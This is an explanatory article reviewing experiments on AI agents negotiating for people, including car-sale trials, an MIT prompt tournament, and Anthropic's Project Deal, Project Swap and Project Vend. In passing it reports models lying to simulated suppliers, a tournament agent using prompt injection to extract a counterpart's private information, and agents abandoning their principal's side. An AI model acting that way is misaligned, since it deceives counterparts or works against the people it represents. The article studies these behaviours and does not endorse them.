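Agents negotiating over several issues do miss joint gains, but the gains missed in the most direct test were modest. In that test, agents bargaining over a car sale missed a deal that could have raised each principal's score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The missed gain was smaller when the agents knew each other's priorities. In a much larger tournament, the clearest joint loss came from talks that ended without a deal.

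Both principals can lose when neither agent finds a trade across issues, or when one agent concedes what its own principal cares about most. A firmer agent would avoid that concession but might still miss the trade. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues proposed negotiation as a test of how well language models act on someone's behalf.

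### Ten terms of a car sale

Cosentino and colleagues had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, interior and warranty. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models. In each trial, random weights set how much each principal cared about each term. Each agent saw its own principal's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible.

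The researchers scored each deal for each principal as

score = (value of the deal − value of the worst allowed deal) / (value of the ideal deal − value of the worst allowed deal)

They also used the worst allowed deal as the reservation value, so almost any deal beat no deal. An agent in this setup could accept poor terms, but almost never terms worse than no deal.

In some trials, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the counterpart's priorities, along with advice never to concede something the counterpart badly wanted without getting something in return. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, with 100 trials in each row.

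| Who had the counterpart's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer's agent | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller's agent | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller's agent had the list, the buyer gained 0.069. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the gain with DeepSeek-R1 was almost the same, at 0.070. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, and with DeepSeek-R1 it was only 0.016. So the list didn't help the seller, though it may not have hurt the seller much.

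These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides, informing only the seller's agent lowers the total from 0.95 to 0.87, because more talks failed. I wouldn't put much weight on this drop, because failures did not rise with DeepSeek-R1, and when Cosentino and colleagues reran the condition without lists for a second experiment, 5% of the talks failed instead of 13%.

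The buyer scores higher in every row partly because each side's score is measured against its own price range. Buyers could pay between $20,000 and $45,000, and sellers could accept between $25,000 and $55,000. At $35,000, the middle of the overlap, the buyer gets 40% of what its range allows and the seller gets 33%.

### Knowing what the counterpart wants

The agents may have failed to notice or remember their counterpart's priorities. To check, the researchers used a language model to extract every statement about what the counterpart wanted from the agents' private reasoning. They counted a statement as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and the direction in which the counterpart wanted to move it.

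Buyers' agents with the list passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks. Sellers' agents improved more slowly. Agents without the list still did better than chance, so they learned something from the conversation. The informed agents only had to repeat what their prompts told them, which makes their high accuracy less impressive, but it shows that they were still using the information when they wrote their offers.

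In one trial, the informed buyer's agent made a sensible start to trading across issues. Before any offer, it noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

### What the agents got for their concessions

Cosentino and colleagues then compared each agent's successive offers. They counted a concession when the agent moved at least one term in the direction it believed the counterpart preferred. For the same change of offer, they also calculated

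own gain = average of (preferred direction × change) over the agent's most important terms

where the preferred direction is +1 if the agent's principal wants more of something and −1 if it wants less. A positive figure means that the agent asked for more on its own priorities while giving way elsewhere.

When Qwen3-235B agents made a concession, their own average gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. The researchers report these averages, not how often a concession came with a gain. When only one side had the list, that side's agent tended to get the least in return for its concessions. With DeepSeek-R1, sellers' agents again averaged a loss, but buyers' agents averaged a small gain against an informed seller.

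This measure can make good bargaining look bad. Suppose the buyer's agent in the earlier delivery and warranty example opens by demanding its preferred terms on both issues, then gives up the warranty and holds firm on delivery. This leads to the best combined deal for the two principals, with 70 for each. But an agent that starts by asking for everything can only lower its demands, so its own gain is zero if the measure covers only delivery and negative if it covers both issues. The measure also misses any concession the counterpart makes in return in its next offer.

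The final terms are better evidence that sellers gave things away. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. On average, their prices were within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer gave way.

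The prices also suggest missed trades. If a buyer cares a lot about price and the seller cares more about other terms, an efficient deal would usually have a low price and give the seller better terms elsewhere. But in 123 sedan negotiations, the final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price and followed the first price proposed much more closely. The researchers show this in scatter plots without giving a correlation, and they didn't vary the opening price, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown.

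### How far the deals fell short

A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one principal better off without making the other worse off. Cosentino and colleagues plotted each agreement by its two scores and measured the distance to the nearest efficient deal. In the second experiment, agents without lists ended up an average of 0.084 away. If moving to an efficient deal benefited both sides equally, each would gain

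0.084 / √2 ≈ 0.06

When both agents had lists of what the other wanted, the distance fell to 0.053, or a little under 0.04 for each side. DeepSeek-R1's distances were slightly larger, but they also fell by about a third. Ignorance of the other side's priorities therefore explains only part of the loss.

The same experiment tested a possible remedy. Before each offer, both agents had to fill in a template with a term to concede, why they would lose little by conceding it, a term to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

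| Agents | Distance, Qwen3-235B | Distance, DeepSeek-R1 | No deal, Qwen3-235B | No deal, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no template | 0.084 | 0.109 | 5% | 8% |
| No lists, template | 0.095 | 0.120 | 5% | 7% |
| Lists, no template | 0.053 | 0.074 | 13% | 11% |
| Lists, template | 0.058 | 0.066 | 20% | 13% |

The template made no clear difference to efficiency in any of the four comparisons. Qwen3-235B agents with lists reached fewer deals when they used it, but with 100 trials per row, the difference could be due to chance.

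One exchange suggests why the template didn't help. The buyer's agent offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller's agent answered that it could include accessories, but only if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Both messages proposed trades, but the second rejected the allowance requested in the first. The template covered what the agent wanted in return, but not whether the counterpart could give it up with little loss, so two agents can follow it and still bargain over the same term.

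### Yielding or missing the trade?

The car sales support the view that missed trades are the main source of joint loss. Sellers' agents with lists were especially accommodating, yet their completed deals were worth slightly more in total than deals made without lists, because buyers gained more than sellers gave up. The increase is small enough to be chance, but if yielding caused a serious joint loss, the total should have fallen. When both agents had lists, deals became more efficient, although sellers did no better.

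Yielding had more to do with how the agents divided the value. The researchers also measured the distance to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. Without lists or templates, that distance was 0.240, nearly three times the distance to the nearest efficient deal. By this standard of balance, most of the gap therefore came from a lopsided division.

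Some of the seller's concessions probably wasted value. If both principals' weights for the contested features came from the same range, the seller would care more than the buyer about roughly half of them. A buyer that wins up to 91% of them must then be winning some that matter more to the seller. In some of those cases, both principals might have preferred the seller to keep its choice and lower the price.

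The prompts may have encouraged this. Cosentino and colleagues told agents to trade strategically and not give things away, but also that "making a deal is important" and that they should seriously consider any offer that seemed reasonable. From turn 16, they told agents to converge. They did not remove these instructions in any experiment, so we can't tell how accommodating the models would have been without them. They also didn't randomly assign some agents to be firmer, which would have tested whether firmness helps agents find trades, as research on people suggests it does.

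### A tournament of negotiating prompts

Firmness and friendliness did vary in a competition led by researchers at MIT. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences between agents came from their prompts.

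In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles. The two contracts covered several issues that the sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. An agent that failed to agree on a contract got 500 points, out of a possible 3,500.

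The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed, the total value the two sides created, the impression they left on the counterpart and how few messages they needed. These criteria give more weight to speed and pleasantness than some principals would.

GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each prompt emphasized warmth and dominance on separate scales from 0 to 100, so a prompt could score high on both. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing that one understood the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm or forceful and advocating one's own interests, for instance by using alternatives as leverage. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed fairly well.

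The next table shows how much an agent's own result changed, on average, when one rating was 50 points higher and the other was the same. The figures are the published estimates multiplied by 50. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Exercise | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | −$1.00* | +$0.50* |
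| Chair | +$3.00 | −$1.00* | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points* | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points* | +10 points* |

Warm agents earned more in all four exercises because they reached more deals, although they earned less within completed deals in three of the exercises. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals over the chair and the employment contract. Dominance had no detectable relation to the chance of a deal in any exercise, so a lack of warmth, rather than firmness itself, was associated with failed talks.

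Together, the ratings account for at most 1% of the variation in points between individual contract negotiations. People also wrote their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have written better prompts in other ways.

### Was the larger total a result of better trades?

Warmer agents also created more value with their counterparts, but only when talks that ended without a deal are counted. Across all talks, a warmth rating 50 points higher went with a combined score for the two sides that was 338 points higher in the employment exercise and 522 points higher in the rental exercise. Among talks that reached a deal, the differences were +3 and −7 points, which are indistinguishable from zero.

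A little arithmetic shows where the value came from. A completed employment contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, while failed talks left them with 1,000. An agent's average total should therefore be close to

4,290 × share of deals + 1,000 × share of failures

The wide range in agents' average totals, from 2,457 to 3,772 points, seems to come almost entirely from differences in how often they closed deals. The lowest deal rate for any agent was 44% and the highest was 84%. Those rates alone would give totals of 2,448 and 3,764 points. Vaccaro and colleagues instead read the range as evidence that agents differ in their skill at finding mutual gains.

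The agents failed to reach a deal in 31% of the employment negotiations and 37% of the rental ones. Each failed employment negotiation left the two principals about 3,290 points worse off than an average deal would have, a loss of about 1,020 points per negotiation when averaged over all the employment negotiations. The principals whose negotiations failed would have gained from agents that were quicker to agree.

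The completed employment contracts hardly differed in total value. After allowing for warmth and dominance, the typical deviation was 87 points, or 2%. This could mean that nearly all the agents found the available trades, or that nearly all missed the same ones. Warm agents' deals weren't worth less in total, as they should have been if those agents had wasted value by yielding on the wrong issues. Their deals weren't worth more either, even though warm agents asked more questions, which might be expected to uncover trades.

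The most successful prompt for the two contracts required its agent to rank the issues, set limits, consider what the counterpart might want and choose a strategy before bargaining. The agent also had to hide these notes from the counterpart. It earned the most points of any agent and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value, though that rank may largely reflect a high rate of agreement. This planning covers more than the single trade in Cosentino and colleagues' template, but we can't tell from one prompt whether it caused the agent's success.

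### Were the warm agents soft?

The lower earnings within completed deals look like a sign of softness. In the table exercise, a warmth rating 50 points higher went with earning $6 less per deal, compared with an average gain of about $50. In the contract exercises, the losses were only around 2% and 3%. The extra deals more than made up for these losses in all four exercises.

Some of these losses may come from which deals are counted rather than from yielding. Suppose a warm agent and a cold agent each gain $50 per deal with easy counterparts. The warm agent also gains $20 per deal with difficult counterparts, while the cold agent fails to reach deals with them. The warm agent's average per deal is lower, although it never gave away more than the cold one. A fairer comparison would include only the counterparts with whom both agents reached a deal.

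Even where warm agents did yield more, they weren't necessarily soft, because the averages combine concessions that saved a deal with concessions that weren't needed. A seller's agent that gives up $6 to save a deal worth $50 has bargained well, but not if the buyer was about to accept anyway.

An agent can be warm in tone while still trying to claim as much value as possible. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, whose prompt told it to build rapport above all and to act as a therapist instead of a negotiator. The prompt also told it to use what it learned "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". The agent often reached deals and claimed value effectively. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. It struggled to claim value because its counterparts often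 walked away.

Therapist 2.0 was therefore warm in tone and firm on substance, though this doesn't show that warm agents in general were. Still, warmth and dominance were related to the results in a roughly additive way, and an agent could be firm without losing detectably more deals. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a counterpart with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when treated coldly. A warm tone would then be less of an advantage, and giving up money along with it would be harder to justify.

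Warm agents' negotiations were about as long as those of colder agents, while negotiations ran about two messages longer when an agent's dominance rating was 50 points higher. After seeing how their agents had done in the table sale, participants made their prompts less warm and more dominant for the final round, even though the warmer agents had earned more.

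## What happened when agents traded for real people?

Anthropic has twice let Claude agents trade real belongings for its employees, and it concludes from both markets that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In Project Deal, run in December 2025, people with a weaker model sold for less and paid more, but rated their deals as equally fair. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees exchanged books, and agents told to be ruthless did only slightly better than agents told to look after everyone. The bigger problem was that the agents knew too little about what the employees wanted to read.

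### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered for Project Deal, and their agents listed more than 500 items. The prices affected what people took home, because each person afterwards received a gift card for their $100 budget, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one would count until they had answered a survey. The run that counted was all-Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to hand over the goods.

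Across the four runs, the agents completed 782 sales at a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. Each sale involved two people, so participants averaged between five and six deals per run.

### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic assigned models to people at random in the mixed runs, so it could estimate how much Opus was worth to a principal. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal.

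| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Seller's price for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Buyer's price for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Opus agents got better prices and also closed more deals. Tougher bargaining alone is unlikely to explain this, because holding out for a better price usually means closing fewer deals. But Opus agents may have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku agents in the same market, so giving everyone Opus wouldn't necessarily bring each person two more deals.

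The two price differences are each about an eighth of the mean price and nearly cancel, so the estimated price would rise by only 23 cents if both the buyer and the seller switched from Haiku to Opus. On price, a better agent therefore helps the person it represents mainly when the counterpart has a worse one. Weak buyers and weak sellers lost about the same amount here, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' consumer sales a weak seller lost far more than a weak buyer.

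These estimates may also reflect more than haggling, because the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures could overstate Opus's effect on prices if Opus agents found better opportunities. The person an agent represents benefits either way, but finding a more eager buyer is a different skill from refusing a low offer.

The sale price can depend heavily on the asking price, as in two sales of the same lab-grown ruby. An Opus agent asked $60, several buyers bid against one another, and the ruby sold for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The $20 gap between the asking prices was two-thirds of the $30 gap between the sale prices. Gaps this wide were rare. Across the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

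Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when selling to Haiku buyers and $18.63 when selling to Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 gap estimated for the same item, so much of it probably comes from the two groups buying different items.

### Did people notice the worse deals?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

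That may be right, but the fairness scale could have hidden it. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent's good purchases and good sales would pull its average in opposite directions.

The survey also asked people to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. With so few people, the true share who would prefer the Opus bundle could plausibly be from about 40% to almost 80%, so the result is compatible with either no preference or a strong preference for Opus.

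People also had little reason to be upset. Someone who made five or six deals with Haiku as their agent lost roughly $14 on price, or around $2.50 per deal. The bundles also differed, and someone who got an item they really wanted may not have minded paying a few dollars more for it.

Even so, weak bargaining should be harder to notice in ordinary life than here. These participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered, but a customer whose agent sells a bike for $38 will normally never learn that another agent could have sold it for $65.

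### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a tough agent, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared the two groups' results.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and could easily have been due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance. Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on whether an item sold.

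This is weaker evidence against tough instructions than it may seem. A high asking price can reflect a valuable item, but it is also a bargaining move, and in the camera sale higher opening prices led to higher final prices. Controlling for the asking price may therefore hide part of the benefit of being aggressive. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for a tough agent may have differed in what they were selling or how badly they wanted to sell it.

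The estimates are imprecise too. A range calculated from the p-value of 0.778 for buyers puts the plausible true effect of aggressive instructions anywhere from a saving of $3.30 to an extra cost of $4.50, which includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Anthropic also notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies did affect how agents performed.

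The agents could follow instructions about manner. The buyer of the folding bike asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept it up from its first post until the deal was closed, even though sounding desperate isn't good bargaining.

### Swapping books

Project Swap tested the effect of instructions more directly because Anthropic wrote them. Each participant brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agent then pitched the book on an open trading floor and made deals with other people's agents, so that everyone could take home a book they would enjoy.

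Realtid, a Swedish business news site, reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that 201 employees in six offices took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless. The other half were also supposed to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku made a difference of about 0.12, six times as much.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. With that many runs, small differences are easier to tell from luck than in Project Deal, which had only two mixed runs. Anthropic again concluded that an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did.

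The cooperative agents did behave differently, sometimes accepting a less preferred book so that every participant would get one, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*. This is soft bargaining on instruction, since the agent gives up something its principal would prefer in order to benefit someone else. If those principals were only 0.02 worse off on average, the agents must have made such concessions rarely or given up books that were only slightly better.

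### Did cooperation cost the whole market anything?

A difference in results between two groups of agents in the same market doesn't show how their instructions affected the market's total value. Every concession by a cooperative agent might have just passed value to someone else, or some concessions might have created value that ruthless agents would have missed.

This is especially likely when people swap goods and nobody can add money. Suppose Ana has a novel and Ben has a biography, with these invented values:

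| | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Biography | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If they keep their own books, the books are worth a total of 0.8 to them. If they swap, Ana loses 0.1 and Ben gains 0.7, so the total rises to 1.4. In a market with money, Ben could pay Ana to agree. Without money, a ruthless agent for Ana refuses, and the gain is lost unless the agents can arrange a longer chain of swaps that also gives Ana something better. A cooperative agent accepts, which makes Ana slightly worse off and Ben much better off.

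Cooperative instructions could therefore raise the total while lowering the scores of the people whose agents follow them. They could also lower the total, if an agent gives a book its principal loves to someone who hardly wants it. Researchers would have to compare whole markets under different instructions to learn which effect is larger.

Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants. If so, better trading instructions could have recovered less than half of the lost value.

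### What the agents did not know

To measure how well the agents understood people, Anthropic asked each participant to rank ten books and compared each ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, so an agent typically put about 27 of the 45 pairs in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls the agents' accuracy surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

NDTV Profit reports that participants gave the ranked lists to their agents. That doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the lists were used to score the agents. An agent that had its principal's list could have copied it and matched every pair.

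An agent that ranks 61% of book pairs correctly will often get its principal the wrong book, even if it bargains perfectly. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the pairs, about 39% of its swaps for a book it ranks higher will leave the principal worse off. When the ranking is wrong, tougher bargaining would make the agent more effective at getting the wrong book.

The meaning of the 0.02 and the 0.12 therefore depends on whose ranking the scores use. If the scores are based on the agents' rankings instead of the participants' own, they measure how well the agents got what they believed the participants wanted. The benefit to the participants would then probably be smaller, because some of the books the agents worked hardest to get would be ones the participants liked less.

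In a more extreme case from Project Deal, one participant arrived to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had matched his taste very well but had no information about what he owned. A lower price would have done little to improve that purchase.

An agent with such gaps can't reliably tell which concessions its principal would mind. In the earlier delivery and warranty example, the buyer lost little by conceding the less important issue, but the buyer's agent had to know which issue that was. Experiments that write the principal's preferences into the prompt can't measure how much a badly informed agent loses.

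### Colleagues, small sums and one developer's models

Real preferences make these markets more lifelike than most experiments, but they also make it harder to tell whether an agent was soft. Project Deal shows that Haiku did worse than Opus for the people it represented, but not that Opus bargained well, since both models might have conceded too much.

We would need the reservation values to judge that. Anthropic had some of them, because sellers gave their minimum prices as well as their asking prices in the interviews. But a minimum named in a short interview may not be the true one. Buyers' limits are even less certain, since an agent could come across something its principal had never mentioned.

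The participants were also coworkers who would see one another again, and some wanted to be generous. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A business that profits from every sale would have more reason to start with a high price, hold out and look for weaknesses in the buyer's agent.

One sale in Project Deal had several of these features. A participant had allowed her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned the $5 limit in the same message. The seller's agent replied that selling them to a fellow Claude felt "cosmically correct", and in the exchange Anthropic published, it didn't ask for more. Revealing a limit and failing to bargain toward it hardly mattered with at most $2 at stake between colleagues, but the same habits would be expensive in the sale of a house.

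Trading only with agents from the same developer may also hide an agent's weaknesses. If two Claude agents both tend to meet in the middle, neither takes advantage of the other, but an agent from another company might. Neither market included such an agent, so the comparison between Opus and Haiku can't show how either would fare against one.

### Rules for bargaining on someone's behalf

Anthropic is consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for a client, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 18, 2026). The article relies on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Realtid's summary, the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The tasks under consideration include haggling over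 a purchase, settling disputes with customer service, and negotiating a better salary.

These two aims can conflict. Project Swap gives a first, small measure of this, since the agents told to consider everyone else got slightly less for their own principals. Most people may accept a gap of 0.02 on a book, but someone negotiating a salary may want an agent that lets the employer look after its own interests. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian account of the same report, adds that Anthropic is studying how insistent agents should be.

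Another idea is for the user to sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. The document could specify whether the user wants a ruthless agent or a considerate one. It could also state a reservation value, so that the agent doesn't mistake a spending limit for a price worth paying.

Anthropic is also considering how far agents should trust one another without becoming "paranoid". In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, one agent tried to get private information out of its counterpart through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message for the other model to obey. An agent that trusts too easily may reveal its principal's limit, but it needs some trust to use honest information about a worn tire or a preferred delivery date.

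According to Realtid, the Project Swap researchers also look to the rules for human agents, noting that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. Judging by the 61% match, the second test matters because an agent can be an excellent negotiator and still misunderstand its client.

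The company is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal. In Project Deal the agents never did, and Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way. Asking once before closing a deal would have caught the duplicate snowboard, and would let sellers reject any price below their minimum. It would do less to prevent ordinary soft bargaining, because a seller asked to approve $38 for a bike can tell whether $38 is acceptable, but not whether the buyer would have paid $65.

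## Does training to be helpful make agents soft?

Training a model to please the people it talks to could plausibly make it a soft negotiator, but most of the evidence is indirect. Small models became less cooperative after such training, and recent Claude models have lied to simulated suppliers to get lower prices. But some customers' agents began to talk like the seller even when told to represent only the customer. Further training on negotiated profit raised one buyer agent's share of the surplus from 24% to 84%, but this would also happen if the agent had lacked practice rather than been too soft.

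### How helpfulness could become softness

A language model first learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then post-train it, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns to favor the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

In most of this training, the person writing to the model is also the person it should help, but in a negotiation the messages come from the counterpart. A model that has learned to accommodate whoever writes to it may therefore accommodate the wrong side. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Echoing*, suggesting that post-training, which developers design for conversations with people, may make agents too accommodating toward one another.

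Prompts can add to the confusion. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the buyer's instructions describe buying "from me, the seller", as if the seller were instructing the buyer.

If training to be helpful makes models bargain softly, a post-trained model should be softer than its own base version, and firm instructions should only partly correct this. Further training on negotiated profit should make the model bargain much harder. That last prediction is a weak test, because practice with feedback should also improve a model that bargained softly only because it lacked skill.

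### Comparing models before and after post-training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds in games where each player can gain by letting the others bear the cost of cooperating. The table shows how often the models cooperated in four of the games when they could see the last 40 rounds. Each range covers four settings of the costs and benefits.

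| Cooperative choice | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to benefit the two other players | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |
| Pay into a pool that everyone shares | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Pay for something everyone receives if one player pays | 70–81% | 42–52% | 34–46% |
| Join a project that needs enough contributors | 86–87% | 72–81% | 70–85% |

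The post-trained models gave less than the base models, the opposite of what the helpfulness explanation predicts. But the base models may have paid roughly at random rather than out of generosity. In the top row, they paid about half the time, regardless of how much the payment benefited the others.

The post-trained models also reacted more to past rounds. When players could see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell on average by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 for fine-tuned models and 11 for models with preference or reward training. One possible reason is that a player who stops cooperating gives the others a reason to stop too, and nobody starts again. Most negotiations are too short for this to happen. When the players made only one decision about the shared pool, models with preference or reward training contributed almost 9 percentage points more often than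 models fine-tuned on examples alone.

A model's willingness to cooperate in such games is also a poor guide to how it bargains. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates of 69% to 71.5% for Anthropic's four most capable models and 1.5% to 6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models. But models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained.

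In the Nash demand game, one of the bargaining games, two players each claim part of a sum and normally receive their claims only if the total doesn't exceed it. Anthropic's models claimed between 32% and 41%. If two agents each claim 41%, 18% goes unclaimed, so this kind of softness leaves both principals with less than they could have had. OpenAI's newest models claimed more. Both companies post-train their models, so post-training in general can't explain the difference, though the details of each company's training might.

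Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, studied something closer to ordinary bargaining. They took records of people dividing money or haggling over a price with a language model, and had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict how likely each person was to accept the current offer. After they excluded pairs that predicted poorly, the base model matched people's choices better in 75 of 79 pairs for dividing money and 25 of 26 for haggling. In the first round, however, the post-trained models usually predicted better.

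Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training steers models toward behavior that people approve of, such as fairness, and away from things people actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating. This would fit the helpfulness explanation, but their measure can't detect softness. They correlated the predicted chance of acceptance with what people did, so a model that rated every offer 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted would score the same. They also tested how models predict people's choices, which may differ from how the models would play.

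### A shop that gave too many discounts

The best-known case of a helpful model giving away money is Project Vend. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Customers talked it into handing out many discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

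Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made Claude "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests", but did not compare Claude with a model trained differently. The shop's customers were also people, many of whom were trying to make the agent misbehave, so the shop was closer to the conversations a model is trained for than a negotiation between two agents would be.

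Some of the shop's other mistakes don't seem to come from helpfulness. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. Filling the order would have pleased the customer and made about $85, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also priced metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up their cost. Anthropic thought that better prompts and business tools would prevent many of these errors.

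### Agents that take the other side's role

Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether firm instructions keep an agent on its principal's side. Their agents booked hotel rooms, bought cars and arranged supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. The researchers looked for "echoing", where an agent drops its own role and talks or acts like its counterpart. In one booking, the customer's agent began to sound like the hotel's and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

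The simplest prompt told the agent only that it was a customer booking a room. The firmest added that it represented the customer's interests alone and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, customers' agents echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations whichever prompt they had. Models that reasoned before answering echoed slightly less often, in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for the others.

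This persistence fits the helpfulness explanation, but the differences between models are harder to explain. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales and 17% of supply deals. GPT-5's rate was between 2% and 10%, and Llama 3.1's was around 10%. If helpfulness training is the cause, it must have affected these models very differently.

Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasize business roles. An assistant's usual job is more like a hotel clerk's than a guest's, so an agent that drops its assigned role might revert to serving customers. That would be a side effect of training to be helpful, but it differs from giving in to please the counterpart.

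Echoing also happens too late to explain early concessions. It began around the eighth turn on average, and conversations with echoing were slightly longer than those without. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether an agent had left its role, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91% of the cases they checked. This doesn't measure how much money the principal lost. Making agents state their role in every message reduced echoing to 9% for the GPT and Claude models tested, so message format also affects echoing.

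### Telling an agent to be disagreeable

Personality instructions can greatly change how much an agent concedes. In a refund dispute in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents gave up more than 40% of the refund by the end, while agents low in agreeableness gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation.

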